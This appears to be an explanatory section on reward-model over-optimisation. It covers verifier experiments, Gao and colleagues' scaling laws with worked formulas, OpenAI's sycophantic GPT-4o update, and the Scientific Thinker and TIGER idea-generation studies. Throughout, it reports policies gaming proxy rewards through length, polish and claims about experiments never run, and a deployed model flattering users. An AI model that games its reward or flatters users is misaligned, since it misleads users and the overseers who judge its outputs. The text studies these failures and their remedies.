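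An experiment in mathematics shows how much damage training against an apparently good verifier can do. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a small model to derive formulas and rewarded it when a verifier marked its answer as matching the known one. They tried three verifiers and measured how often each one's verdicts matched human judgments on 168 difficult cases.

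| Verifier | Agreement with people | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 |
| Small model fine-tuned to check answers | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| Fixed rules | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The 6% figure understates how good the fixed rules are, because the researchers chose cases on which the rules disagreed with a strong language model. But the fine-tuned verifier agreed with people on more than four fifths of these cases, and training against it still made the policy worse. Judging essays or research ideas is harder than checking an answer against a known one, so a reward model for them is unlikely to be safer to train against.

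Training can also change which kind of reward model looks best. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), generative reward models that reason before answering consistently score higher on validation tests than those that answer directly, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a policy is trained against them.

### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen over-optimisation in summaries, but measuring it precisely with human raters would take very many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. At every stage they could compare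 the score the policy was trained to raise with the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty given earlier, taken over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-$n$ selection, it depends only on the number of outputs sampled:

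$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 16 outputs, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality followed one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

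Here $\alpha$ reflects how much quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. The table applies the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only to illustrate the curve's shape.

| Outputs sampled | Divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
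| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2.5 in this example, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also led to better results. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

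Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for luck, so quality rises less than the score does. When both are normally distributed, the fraction of the score's rise that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the noise in a reward model's score has a third of the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings 0.75 points of quality on average, so quality never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall seen in training mainly to features such as length, which track quality in the training comparisons but stop doing so in more extreme outputs. The shape of the curve of quality against score therefore gives some evidence of whether a reward model has learned a noisy version of the standard or a surface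 cue.

Because a reward model supplied the labels, these experiments left out human raters' mistakes. A policy that reached the highest possible gold score could still have learned to exploit such mistakes.

Later work found the same pattern even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which is consistent with the critics' expectation that removing one cue leaves others in place.

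Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among outputs, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is large enough, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

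In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, even when noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth was clearly slow. The theory also treats the quality of each output as unrelated to that of any other, so a comparison gives no information about outputs outside it. A model that had learned a general standard would not face this limit. The reward models in the experiments generalised to 128 new prompts, so the theory may fit the curve well without correctly explaining it.

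### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

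Changing the weights on the signals can change which answer scores higher, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but if the weights are equal, the flattering one scores higher by 0.25.

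OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI's measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what training had already rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. They may have been applying a tacit criterion that none of the measurements captured. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases on the basis of such judgements, even when user trials look good.

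OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account is an early assessment of several changes made together, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had also changed the reward, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed as they continued optimising. The episode is therefore better evidence that one signal can displace another than it is of over-optimisation in the strict sense.

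### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge, their model for predicting citations, to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Because a single idea is hard to score, Scientific Judge compares every idea in a batch of $G$ with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

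$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 if it loses. For example, a batch of eight ideas needs 28 pairwise comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71.

The researchers trained Scientific Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. They tested it on 200 other papers from those months and 200 from later in the year. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on whether its idea or the original model's had more potential impact. As a control, they also trained policies against the language model used to build Scientific Judge, as it was before training on citations.

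| Policy and the judge that trained it | Wins, same months | Wins, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 30 billion parameters, Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters, untrained judge | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Training the larger policy against an ordinary language model that had not been trained on citations raised its win rate from an expected 50% to more than 70%. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points on papers from the same months and 12.5 on later ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from qualities that both the untrained judge and the three evaluators favoured. These could be signs of a good idea, or just of an ambitious, well-written abstract.

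The evaluators were only partly independent of the training signal. They were different models from Scientific Judge, so exploiting a quirk peculiar to Scientific Judge would probably not have raised the win rate. But ideas that fit a preference shared by language models would have raised both the reward and the win rate. Tong and colleagues also compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the three evaluators. Scientific Thinker won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Any tendency of the evaluators to prefer their own ideas would have lowered these win rates.

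The researchers acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models and did not carry out any of the ideas. This matters because Scientific Judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers. An abstract for a study that hasn't been done can describe better results than the study would produce, and the citation data would not have taught the judge to discount such claims.

### TIGER and one researcher's taste

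In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the results. Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas in response to 400 requests for research ideas that people had submitted to an online tool. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated all 2,000 ideas. For each of these five raters, Gu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter policy.

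The ratings give reason to doubt that language models can stand in for researchers. Reward models trained on the two researchers' ratings predicted their preferences with 76.6% and 80.0% accuracy. Each researcher's model also predicted the other's preferences with about 75% accuracy. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were only 46% to 67% accurate. Part of this gap may come from differences in the rating scales and in the information that the reward models received. Still, a panel of language models may prefer ideas that these two researchers would not.

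TIGER learns from a fixed set of ratings, so nobody corrects the reward model when the policy finds its errors. Gu and colleagues expected the policy to exploit polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody had run. They therefore had a language model rewrite each idea in neutral terms before the reward model scored it. A separate quality judge gave the idea a score $q_k$ from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward was

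$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_k}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}.$$

The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and rises to 2 points at 4,000. An idea with a taste score of 4.6, quality scores of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, a valid format and a length of 2,500 characters would lose 1 point for quality and 0.5 for length, leaving a reward of 3.1.

Gu and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models whose taste they had modelled, compared the results with those of the full method.

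| Part removed | Terra preferred the full method |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Learned taste | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

Without the quality judge, the policy trained mainly to satisfy a model of Terra's taste, and Terra rejected the results nine times out of ten. Neutral rewriting was still in place but did not prevent this. The learned taste helped, since removing it also made the ideas worse, but it was not a safe target by itself. The result for neutral rewriting could be due to chance.

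The human results are less certain. One researcher preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. The evidence for individual taste is stronger among the language models. Each model preferred the policy trained on its own ratings, and policies trained on the other models' ratings won between 3% and 37% of the time. Gu and colleagues did not repeat this test with the two researchers.

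### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model, because the new comparisons include the outputs on which it errs. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. Each added round therefore helps less, and going from eight rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to two. Their derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

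Aggarwal and colleagues found that judges trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than judges trained on other outputs. The labels came from known answers. Research ideas have no such answers, so experts would have to read and rate a new batch in every round, and any errors the experts shared would remain.

Penalties for drift are easy to apply, but may only slow the drift. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's size, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the allowed divergence grow with $\log(pM)$. For $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 1\%$, $\log(pM)$ is about 8 nats, though developers would rarely know $p$.

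A tight limit on drift also keeps the policy close to what it already writes. Best-of-16 selection stays within 1.84 nats of the original model, but it can return only outputs that model produces fairly often. If the model writes an excellent essay once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 16 will almost never include one.

Stopping training early requires knowing when true quality has peaked, which the reward score doesn't show. In *R-Align*'s experiment, regular tests on other tasks revealed the collapse while the reward was still rising. When the standard is a matter of taste, somebody has to judge samples throughout training and notice the relevant fault.

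Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a policy gains nothing by fooling only one of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned the same cue, and a policy that exploits it could fool them all. Using the lowest score can penalise original work, because the models are likely to disagree about outputs unlike any in their training data. An essay with a new idea could receive the same low score as one that exploits an error.

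### A test of whether the standard was learned

Researchers can check a reward model's scores against raters' preferences during training. If the policy's outputs score 2 points higher than the original model's, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer them 88% of the time. Researchers could pause training at several points, have competent raters compare the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, and use the same formula to convert the raters' choices back into a gap in quality.

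Even if the reward model has learned the standard, random error will make real gains smaller than predicted ones. In the earlier example, where three quarters of each gain is real, predicted gains of 1, 2 and 4 points would correspond to real gains of 0.75, 1.5 and 3. It would be good evidence that the reward model had learned the standard if this fraction stayed roughly constant as the policy moved well beyond the original comparisons. If the fraction fell steadily, or quality itself declined, the policy would probably have found a proxy.

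The raters would need more time or better tools than those who supplied the training labels. Researchers would also need a control policy, as Tong and colleagues had, whose rewards came from the same reward model before it was trained on any comparisons. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the standard came from the comparisons or from pretraining. The judge of philosophical arguments hasn't yet been tested as a reward for training, but it would be a good candidate because the people who rated the original critiques could also rate the policy's new ones.
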